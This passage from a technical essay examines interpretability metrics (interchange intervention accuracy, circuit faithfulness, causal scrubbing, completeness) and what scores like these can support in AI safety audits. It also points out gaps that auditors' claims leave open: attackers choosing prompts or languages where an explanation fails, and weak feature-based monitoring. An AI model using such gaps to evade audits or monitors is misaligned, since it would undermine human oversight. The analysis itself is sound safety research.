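Some swaps should not change the answer. If the base and the source both lie inside the price bracket, the answer should still be "yes" after swapping "above the lower bound". A site with no role in the computation passes every such test, provided that the network answers the base correctly.

Suppose 40% of swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. A site that does nothing then scores 40%, and a raw score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Rescaling puts the useless site at zero and a perfect one at one:

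$$\frac{\text{raw} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.75$$

If the swap never spoils an answer that should have stayed the same, the 75% is the success rate on swaps that had to change the answer. In every hundred swaps, all 40 that should leave the answer unchanged succeed, so the other 45 successes come from the 60 that had to change it.

The score with no intervention is only one possible baseline. Wu and colleagues tested another by replacing the learned rotation with a random one, which gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and about 0.60 for the other two. Rescaling their results against these baselines makes the contrast much sharper.

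| Algorithm tested on Alpaca | Best raw IIA | Approximate floor | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lower and upper bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Whole bracket | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The whole-bracket algorithm's raw score is only 14 points below that of the algorithm with both bounds, but after rescaling, its score is less than half of the other algorithm's.

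Wu and colleagues also treat the model's task accuracy as a rough ceiling on IIA, because an algorithm that never errs cannot fully match a network that does. This is reasonable, but when they kept only the prompts that Alpaca answered correctly, the IIA of the algorithm with both bounds rose only from 0.86 to 0.88. Mistakes on the original prompts therefore do not explain the 12% of interventions that still failed.

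### Results on a common benchmark

The Alpaca study used its own task and algorithms. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark that fixes the tasks, algorithms and input pairs in advance so that others can compare interpretability methods on them. They tested only examples that the model answered correctly. The table gives the IIA of DAS as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

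| Variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple multiple choice | 95 (97) | 94 (100) |
| Position of the answer, simple multiple choice | 77 (93) | 77 (91) |
| Answer letter, school science questions | 88 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Position of the answer, school science questions | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (85) | 75 (83) |
| Country of a city | 57 (67) | 58 (64) |
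| Language of a city | 62 (70) | 63 (70) |
| The carried one in two-digit addition | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

Scores are highest for the answer letter, which is almost the output itself, and lower for variables in the model's intermediate steps. A safety claim would usually concern those intermediate steps, since learning that a model represents "refuse" just before it refuses is not much use.

The carry variable in addition is the clearest failure. In 17 + 25, the units add to more than nine, so the algorithm carries a one and the answer is 42. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which has none, should give 32. Mueller and colleagues judged Gemma-2's results to be at chance and saw only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They leave open whether the models lack the variable or store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues had also noted that a failed search with their own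 method does not prove that the structure is absent, because the search covers only certain kinds of representation and only the algorithms that somebody thought to test.

DAS did best overall. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw coordinates of the activations, which is discouraging for any plan that relies on such features to monitor a model, as Grosse's sketch might have to. Mueller and colleagues also included the Mary and John task, but they scored it by the squared error in the predicted logit difference, so those results are not on the same scale as the others.

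These scores also need to be compared with their floors, meaning the scores a useless site would get. For facts about cities, the floor is roughly 50%, because half of the test prompts ask about an attribute other than the one the researcher swaps. For addition, the researchers' description of their pairs implies a floor nearer 25%. If those floors are right, Llama-3.1's 65% for the carried one is further above its floor than its 64% for a city's country, although Mueller and colleagues describe the country result more favourably. The floor for addition may be higher, because they treated scores of 35% and even 44% as chance. Without an agreed floor for each task, it is hard to say which result is better.

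More recent work suggests that a score measured on one trained network may not hold for another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ran swaps on ten copies of a small language model that differed only in the random seed used in training. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate on the Mary and John task. In one copy, swapping a single attention head transferred the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the best single head did so on 23.6%. During one training run, the best head's share also fell from 93% to 29% while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. A developer who keeps training a model after the audit would therefore have to repeat the measurement, even if the model's behaviour looks the same.

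### Two readings of a 90% score

Suppose an auditor has accounted for the floor and has a score of 90%. As with the 87% for the Mary and John circuit, the missing 10% could be noise or another mechanism. If it is noise, the site holds the right variable on every input, but about one swap in ten fails anyway. If it is another mechanism, the algorithm is exactly right on most inputs and wrong on the rest.

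The difference matters for a safety case. If the algorithm describes how a model refuses dangerous requests, random noise would make the auditor's predictions a little unreliable on all requests. But a separate mechanism might handle every request in a particular language, and the auditor's account of refusal would be worthless there. A high average score would give no assurance against an attacker who found that language.

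An IIA of 90% also doesn't mean that the algorithm holds on 90% of inputs, because every swap involves two inputs. If a swap works only when the algorithm holds on both, and the algorithm holds on a share $q$ of inputs, the IIA is $q^2$. An algorithm that holds on 90% of inputs would then have an IIA of 81%, and an IIA of 90% would imply that the algorithm holds on about 95% of inputs.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis that scores 70% is mostly successful or could be completely misleading. They studied GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, a task with 1,000 possible inputs. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the full sum remained. In the layers between, the three algorithms that add two of the numbers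 first all got intermediate scores, and $(a+b)+c$ scored highest.

One algorithm scored 100% at every layer. Its only intermediate variable is the complete sum, which it outputs. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network reaches the answer. A hypothesis that describes very little of the computation can easily get a high IIA, so they also measure a hypothesis's strength, which is the share of inputs it explains with something other than the trivial model.

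The method tries to assign each input to an algorithm that fits it. For each candidate algorithm, it builds a graph in which every input is a point and the line between two inputs has weight 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. It starts with the best-connected inputs and adds more as long as the average weight stays at or above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group found for any algorithm to that algorithm, then repeats the procedure with the remaining inputs. It assigns inputs that no algorithm can explain to the trivial model.

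The result is a combined causal model, in which the network might add $a$ and $b$ first on some inputs and $b$ and $c$ first on others. In a second task, a logic problem with 64 possible inputs, some single algorithms explained half of the inputs or fewer at 100% IIA. A combination of two explained 75%, and another combination explained 88%. This suggests that that small network used different mechanisms on different inputs.

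This procedure picks the inputs after seeing which swaps succeeded, and any hypothesis looks better if the cases where it fails can be set aside. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by training a classifier to predict whether the algorithm will hold for each input outside the original sample.

They tried it on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten short statements about who filled what with which drink and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. This held well for statements near the start and at the end of the list, but badly for those in the middle. A classifier that used only the position selected a set of unseen inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 90%. The IIA was 98% on the set selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features.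 The failures followed a pattern that the researchers could describe in a few words.

Li and colleagues also found a case in which the hypothesized algorithm was wrong. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", and one site scored about 0.78 as the location of the final answer. The site was actually tracking C. On the inputs where the swaps worked, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the final answer was the same as C. An auditor who took a score of 0.78 to mean that the model stores its decision at that site would have been wrong about every case in which "A and B" determined the answer.

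Sometimes interventions fail on most of the input space. When Li and colleagues looked for a subspace encoding a city's language in Llama-3.1, the one they learned had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but around 98% within groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Interventions worked between cities that shared a language and mostly failed between languages. Since the variable is supposed to distinguish languages, 98% among cities that share one is a poor result. An auditor should check whether the variable changes within the region where the score is high.

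### What an auditor may write

To support the claim that a model implements a particular algorithm, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) should be close to 100% on input pairs for which that algorithm and its alternatives predict different outputs. The failures also shouldn't be concentrated in any group of inputs. Even then, the claim covers only the kinds of input the auditor tested. Wu and colleagues say that 100% IIA would justify claiming that they had found a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one.

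If the failures do cluster in one region, the permitted wording is "the model implements this algorithm on these inputs", where "these inputs" are the ones outside that region. The auditor must describe them clearly enough that someone else can tell whether a new input is included, and must add that the mechanism on the remaining inputs is unknown. A safety case could use such a claim if the developer can restrict the model to those inputs or detect when it receives others.

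If the failures are scattered, "approximates" is the right word, and the score and its floor should be reported with it. An auditor who has not checked where the failures fall cannot choose between these wordings, and can report only that the algorithm predicted 90% of the swaps tested. By this standard, "implements" was too strong for Alpaca. "Approximates" fits an IIA of 0.86 better, unless someone can show which prompts account for the failures.

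Published work has no agreed IIA threshold for success. The table lists the thresholds that these studies and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) used. The 2026 paper tested simplified accounts of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and none reached the paper's threshold of 0.90 when each variable was swapped half of the time.

| Work | Level treated as success | Reason for the level |
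|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, on DAS | 100% | The definition of exact abstraction |
| Geiger and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction* | A cutoff $\eta$ with no set value | Left to the user |
| Wu and colleagues | Task accuracy, here 0.85 | The model's own errors limit the score |
| Mueller and colleagues | No pass mark | The benchmark compares methods |
| Pîslar and colleagues | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 | None for the particular values |
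| Li and colleagues | 0.98 of pairs within a group | Tolerates minor noise and makes the search easier |
| *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | 0.90 | Applied without a derivation |
| He and colleagues | 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 | None for the particular values |

Where the researchers gave a reason for their threshold, it came from the definition, the model's accuracy or the practicalities of the search. None of the reasons concerned how much harm would follow if the claim were wrong. Studies about adding numbers had no need to consider that, but an auditor cannot assume that this literature has shown 0.90 to be a safe threshold.

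The choice of threshold can also hide the gaps in an explanation that an auditor is looking for. In the logic task that Pîslar and colleagues studied, every algorithm passed on all 64 inputs at a threshold of 0.8. Gaps in what the algorithms explained appeared only when the researchers raised the threshold.

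## Circuit faithfulness scores and the choices behind them

A faithfulness score tests a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour, whereas interchange intervention accuracy tests a claim about which algorithm the network uses. To compute a faithfulness score, researchers name a circuit, ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They don't have to say what any part of the circuit computes, so they can score a circuit that a search program found and nobody has tried to understand. But they have to decide how to run the test, and those decisions can change the score as much as the choice of circuit can.

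### The formula

The usual formula, which Mueller and colleagues adopted for their benchmark, is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong answer. $m(M)$ is its value for the full model, $m(C)$ is its value when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value for the empty circuit, with every model component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1, or 100%, means it matches the full model.

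The empty circuit matters as a baseline because an ablated model can still produce some of the behaviour, or its opposite. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3, and the replacement activations come from a prompt with the opposite answer, so the empty circuit has a logit difference of −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 is halfway from −3 to 3, so it scores 50%, whereas it would score 0% without the baseline.

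Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% for the Mary and John task without subtracting a baseline. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, which gives 3.10/3.56, or 87%. Subtracting a baseline would probably have changed the score little. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so if every head produces its average output, the last position has no information about which name appeared twice. The logit difference should then average about zero over many randomly chosen names.

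### How Wang and colleagues found their circuit

They worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a Mary and John sentence, but replaced one head's activation with its value on a version of the sentence that used three unrelated names. The replacement affected only one chosen route, such as the direct route from that head to the output, which bypasses all other heads. If the logit difference fell, the head was contributing to the right answer along that route.

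Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Three of them copy a name to the output, and two others made the model favor the right name less. Wang and colleagues then found four heads that determine where the three copying heads attend. They traced back one more step to the heads that detect the repetition.

The test that produced the 87% score left every MLP block intact. In a separate check, removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore describes the 26 attention heads together with every MLP block, a much larger part of GPT-2 Small than "a circuit of 26 heads" suggests.

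Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit, without the heads that push against the right name or the backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 (about 3%) of the full model's, while the circuit they preferred was off by 13%. One likely reason is that leaving out the opposing heads, which lower the logit difference, compensates for other missing parts. Anyone who ranked the two circuits by faithfulness would choose the cruder one, although Wang and colleagues found it much easier to show that it was incomplete.

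### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, three researchers tested the same circuit again and changed only the method of measurement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them;
- which replacement values to use;
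- which token positions to ablate;
- whether to destroy the signal in a working run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices. The table shows how the score of the Mary and John circuit changed when they varied the method.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
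| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Replace with values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the replacement values over more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
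| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues think these scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections. They were particularly concerned about the version closest to the original hypothesis, in which they ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies. Its median score was well over 100%.

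#### Replacement values

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, while mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes only what varies between them. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names, so each head's output could still indicate that a name should come next, but not which name. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model picks the right one.

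Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program so that its true mechanism was known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) makes the model fail, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. An earlier study had tested three search methods that used replacements from other inputs, but judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so all three appeared to miss part of the mechanism. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that replacement requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

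The same thing could easily happen in a safety audit. Suppose an auditor studies how a model refuses harmful requests and averages activations over harmful requests only. Mean ablation then preserves the information that a request is harmful, because this is true of every request in the average. A circuit could get a high score without containing the components that detect harm, which are probably the ones an attacker would try to fool.

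Researchers disagree about which replacement value is best. The group that developed causal scrubbing objects to averages because a component may never produce its average value in practice, so the rest of the model may respond to it unpredictably. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends using averages, or mean ablation, partly because it leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. But the paper concedes that circuits are much harder to find if they must still work when each supposedly irrelevant component takes values from random training text.

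Values from another prompt also affect the result, because they carry that prompt's answer. Miller and colleagues saw this in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because the model then named that athlete's sport.

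Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with the constant that least damages the model's performance. This avoids attributing damage to the loss of the component when an odd replacement value caused it. The auditor still has to choose the prompts and the performance measure, and the least damaging constant depends on both.

Faithfulness scores are still sensitive to the choice of replacement values in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) took these values from a corrupted prompt in all its main comparisons, then tested averages instead (mean ablation). Two circuits for completing Python documentation, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of zero under mean ablation, while a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that held up under other replacement rules generally kept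 most of the model's connections, which suggests that the choice matters more for the small circuits researchers want, since these require ablating more of the model.

#### Components and connections

A circuit can be a list of components or a list of connections between them. If researchers test a list of connections by ablating whole components, every component in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections, including ones the circuit leaves out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of circuits for copying a repeated sequence by up to 85 percentage points, in tests on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

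For the Mary and John circuit, Miller and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction, with a higher score when they kept only the listed connections. Removing connections can raise a logit difference if some of them favored the wrong answer. So a reader who knows only that a test was run on whole components cannot correct the score, or even tell whether it is too high or too low. Miller and colleagues' rule is to test a circuit at the level at which researchers specified it. Wang and colleagues tested whole components even though they had specified the connections between them.

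#### Measures of behaviour

The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit can get a perfect score even when its output is very different from the full model's. Suppose that on one sentence GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, while the circuit gives "Mary" 7% and "John" 0.2%. In both cases "Mary" is 35 times as likely as "John", so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. But the circuit gives the right name only a seventh of the probability that the full model does, and it will usually output another word.

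Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two complete sets of probabilities. If $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the circuit's,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the example it is at least 0.67, even if all the other words count as a single outcome. It is the stricter test, but it also penalises the circuit for failing to reproduce behaviour unrelated to the choice between names. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will output a password probably needs the password's probability, since a logit difference between two passwords could stay the same while both became much more likely.

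### Errors that cancel

Even when researchers agree on the method, an average can make a bad circuit look perfect. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has logit differences of 1 and 5. If the baseline is zero, the score is

$$\frac{1 + 5}{3 + 3} = 100\%$$

The circuit is wrong by 2 on both prompts. Calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging doesn't reveal this, because the average of 33% and 167% is also 100%. The average absolute error does reveal it, because it is 2, or two thirds of the model's logit difference.

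When the model's logit difference varies across prompts, the faithfulness score depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 5 and 0.6. The ratio of the averages is 5.6/6.1, or 92%. But the percentages for the two prompts are 83% and 600%, which average 342%. The second prompt dominates this average because the model's logit difference there is close to zero, so an error of only 0.5 becomes a very large percentage. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the ratio of averages, which avoids this problem but still lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

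Miller and colleagues found that a few prompts in the Mary and John circuit had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and that even the middle half of the prompts had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. In a safety case, the worst score may matter more than the average, at least when an attacker can choose the prompt.

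### Scores above 100%

A faithfulness score above 100% means that the circuit shows more of the behaviour than the full model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences with a temporary grammatical ambiguity, reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%. This is not better than 100%, because the aim was to explain what the full model does.

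*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a study of how models learn from examples in their prompts, gives the clearest explanation of how this happens. Gao and Gao gave a model a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and asked it to label another. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads find earlier sentences of the same type and copy their labels. About two dozen other heads, the "brakes", make the model less likely to choose whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the margin nearly tripled, but the model became biased towards the most recent label.

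To test faithfulness, the researchers kept the heads they had named and replaced the output of every other head, but only at the position where the model gives its answer. Because everything earlier in the prompt ran normally, the test shows whether the named heads can read the stored labels, but not whether the circuit explains how the model stored them. The table gives the results when the replacement values come from other prompts with the same two labels. The scores are calculated with the formula, using the row for no heads as the baseline.

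| Heads kept | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, rarer words | Score, "foo" and "bar" | Score, rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 | 100% | 100% |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0% | 0% |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 | 59% | 51% |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 | 229% | 233% |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. Without the baseline, the scores are 49% for "foo" and "bar" and 59% for the rarer words, so which labels the circuit handles better depends on the formula.

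The larger circuit outperforms the full model because the heads it leaves out also weaken, on balance, the model's preference for the right label. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, which seems too strong. They have good evidence that the 189 heads are enough to produce the right label, but the circuit overstates the model's preference for that label by a factor of more than two, so the heads outside it clearly matter. If the behaviour were harmful, the missing heads might be what normally restrains it, and an auditor who accepted any score of at least 100% would have no reason to look for them.

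The study also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, keeping only the named heads preserved none of the margin and did no better than keeping no heads. Their first attempt at a matched average mistakenly mixed prompts that used different pairs of labels, which moved results by up to 1 in either direction, compared with a total margin of 0.55 for "foo" and "bar".

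### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check only whether the right components are in the circuit. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a stricter test that also checks whether each component does what it is claimed to do. Redwood staff had also worked on the Mary and John circuit.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since both inputs pass the check. If the hypothesis treats another component as irrelevant, its activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back through the network from the output, making every replacement the hypothesis permits in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

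Redwood Research measures the result as the share of loss recovered. Loss is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when researchers shuffle the model's outputs among the inputs, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss. The formula has the same form as the faithfulness formula.

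The researchers tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The claim that three particular heads pass the important information to the output recovered 93%. When they added claims about where two of those heads get their information, the score fell to 88%. Adding claims about the third head instead gave 84%, and all the claims together gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail, which means the higher score alone is not a good reason to prefer the 93% explanation.

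It is also unclear how good 72% is. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, compared with 4.30 for shuffled outputs and almost zero for the intact model. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which counts as 87% of the loss recovered. Shuffled outputs are an easy baseline to beat because the model is nearly always confident, and confident wrong answers add a lot to the loss. The researchers still thought the explanation meaningful because the scrubbed model stays confident, so its wrong answers also add a lot to its loss.

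A second experiment tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the loss. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow through several additional paths.

Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the Mary and John paper, later applied causal scrubbing to that circuit. It recovered 50% of the logit difference when all the MLPs worked normally, and 22% in a stricter version that allowed fewer paths through them. Variengien said these figures differed from the original 87% because replacing activations with values from other prompts does more damage than replacing them with averages, and because causal scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the original test let each component in the circuit receive everything the others sent. The results varied widely,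 with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien thought the explanation was not as good as the faithfulness score had suggested, though not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis either, because errors can cancel here too. Suppose a network is meant to add up a list of numbers that always ends in 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Under a false hypothesis, the network ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing that number at random with 1 or −1. The error stays at 2 in half of the cases, falls to 0 in a quarter, and rises to 4 in a quarter. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

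A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but a lower score could mean either that the explanation was good enough for safety work or that it was too incomplete to be useful. The researcher proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail, and eventually regretted that the group had tried to produce faithful explanations at all.

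### Scores over many circuit sizes

Search programs usually rank the parts of a model by importance and keep those above a cutoff, so the faithfulness score depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff. Mueller and colleagues remove this choice by testing each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then plot faithfulness $f$ against the share of connections $k$ and calculate two areas:

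$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuits behave like the model, and 0 is the best value. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at nearly every size, its CPR would be about 1.5, which looks excellent. Its CMD would be about 0.5, the same as for circuits that recover only half of the behaviour. CMD is more relevant to a safety claim because Mueller and colleagues designed it to capture components that suppress a behaviour as well as those that promote it.

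The best methods had a CMD of 0.02 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small and 0.01 in Llama-3.1 8B. On the harder set of school science questions, the best result for Llama was 0.18. Randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7.

CMD averages over circuits of all sizes, so a CMD of 0.02 does not mean that a small circuit is 98% faithful. If every circuit with less than a tenth of the connections had a faithfulness of zero and every larger circuit matched the model exactly, the CMD would still be only 0.1. The absolute value is also applied to each circuit's overall score rather than to individual prompts, so CMD misses errors that cancel between prompts.

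The benchmark confirms on full-sized tasks what Miller and colleagues had found in their tiny transformer. Mueller and colleagues ran one search method on GPT-2 Small with three kinds of replacement value, then tested all the resulting circuits with values from a contrasting prompt. The circuits found with contrasting-prompt values had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for those found with averages and 0.30 for those found with Li and Janson's optimal constants. This gap is weak evidence of which search found the true mechanism, because one search had the advantage of using the same ablation as the test.

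### Attribution graphs

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how a model produces a particular answer to a particular prompt. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, using features that people can try to interpret. The graph then shows how strongly the input tokens and features influence other features and the output. It also contains error nodes for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.

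Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over all nodes. The average gives more weight to nodes that matter more for the output. Suppose the influence passes through three steps, and at each step 10% comes from an error node. The completeness score is 90%, but the replacement score is $0.9^3$, or 73%, because it excludes influence that comes from an error at any step.

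Researchers calculate both scores from the graph without intervening on the model, so they have to test separately whether changing a feature in the real model has the effect that the graph predicts. The graph also takes as given where each attention head attends, without explaining why, so both scores can be high even when the answer depends mainly on where the heads attend. "Completeness" has a narrower meaning here than it does for circuits, because an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Its completeness score cannot show whether the model has a backup mechanism that is inactive on that prompt.

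### Levels treated as good enough

Published work on circuits has no more of an agreed pass mark than work on interchange interventions.

| Work | Level treated as good enough | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No pass mark; they reported 87% as support for the circuit | None, but they also tested completeness |
| Redwood Research | 95% of loss recovered, according to one researcher | Intuition |
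| *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* | No pass mark; 0.20 counted as on par with earlier work | Comparison with earlier circuits |
| Miller and colleagues | No pass mark; scores should also vary little between prompts | A good average can conceal large errors |
| Mueller and colleagues | No pass mark; a CMD of 0 is ideal | The benchmark compares search methods |
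| Bayat Makou and colleagues | A "substantial fraction" of the model's performance | Part of their definition of a circuit |
| Gao and Gao | At least the full model's margin | Removing the remaining heads does no harm on balance |

The levels are also not comparable. The Mary and John circuit would pass a threshold of 80% under the original test and fail it badly under causal scrubbing, even though the circuit and the model are the same. A safety case that sets a threshold would therefore have to specify the replacement values, the measure of behaviour and the method of averaging, and the developer would have to commit to them before seeing the scores.

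## Circuit completeness and claims that a mechanism is absent

A faithfulness score measures how well a circuit works when the rest of the model is disabled. To claim that a mechanism is absent, an auditor has to find out whether the rest of the model could do the same job without the circuit, which the score doesn't measure.

### Completeness and minimality

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each produce a behaviour alone. The model's logit difference is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. An auditor finds A, identifies it as the circuit and ablates everything else. The logit difference is still 3, so the circuit scores 100% for faithfulness. A developer then tries to eliminate the behaviour by removing A from the full model, but the logit difference stays at 3 because B still produces the behaviour.

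Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch cases like this. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the full model. The researcher picks a subset $K$ of the circuit, removes it from both the circuit and the model, and compares what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The circuit is complete if this number is small for every $K$. When $K$ is empty, the comparison is the ordinary test of faithfulness. When $K$ is head A, the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 3, so the incompleteness score is 3, the maximum in this example. A circuit that contains both heads passes because it exactly matches the model's behavior whichever heads the researcher removes.

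The full model is always a complete circuit of itself, but it explains nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore also test for minimality, which means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other components after whose removal $v$ makes a large difference:

$$\text{minimality}(v) = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ accounts for redundancy. Removing A alone changes nothing, so a test without $K$ would discard it as irrelevant. If the researcher removes B first, removing A then causes the full 3-point drop. In the Mary and John circuit, every head passed with a difference of at least 1% of the model's normal logit difference. An auditor claiming that a mechanism is absent can tolerate a few useless heads, which only make the circuit harder to understand, but missing heads are a much more serious problem.

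### Why nobody checks every subset

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many sentences. The 189 heads that Gao and Gao kept in their study of in-context learning have more than $10^{56}$ subsets.

Wang and colleagues tested a small sample of subsets. They removed ten random ones, then each group of heads that shares a function, and the incompleteness scores were all small. These results alone would have been good grounds for calling the circuit complete. But the researchers also built ten subsets one head at a time, choosing each addition to make the score as large as possible. The worst of these had an incompleteness of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers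 could not explain why they mattered.

The cruder comparison circuit failed the tests on random subsets and on whole groups, so those tests have some value. But under the deliberate search, the two circuits did about equally badly. A report that a circuit "passed a completeness test" therefore means little unless the auditor also describes how hard they searched for a subset that would break it.

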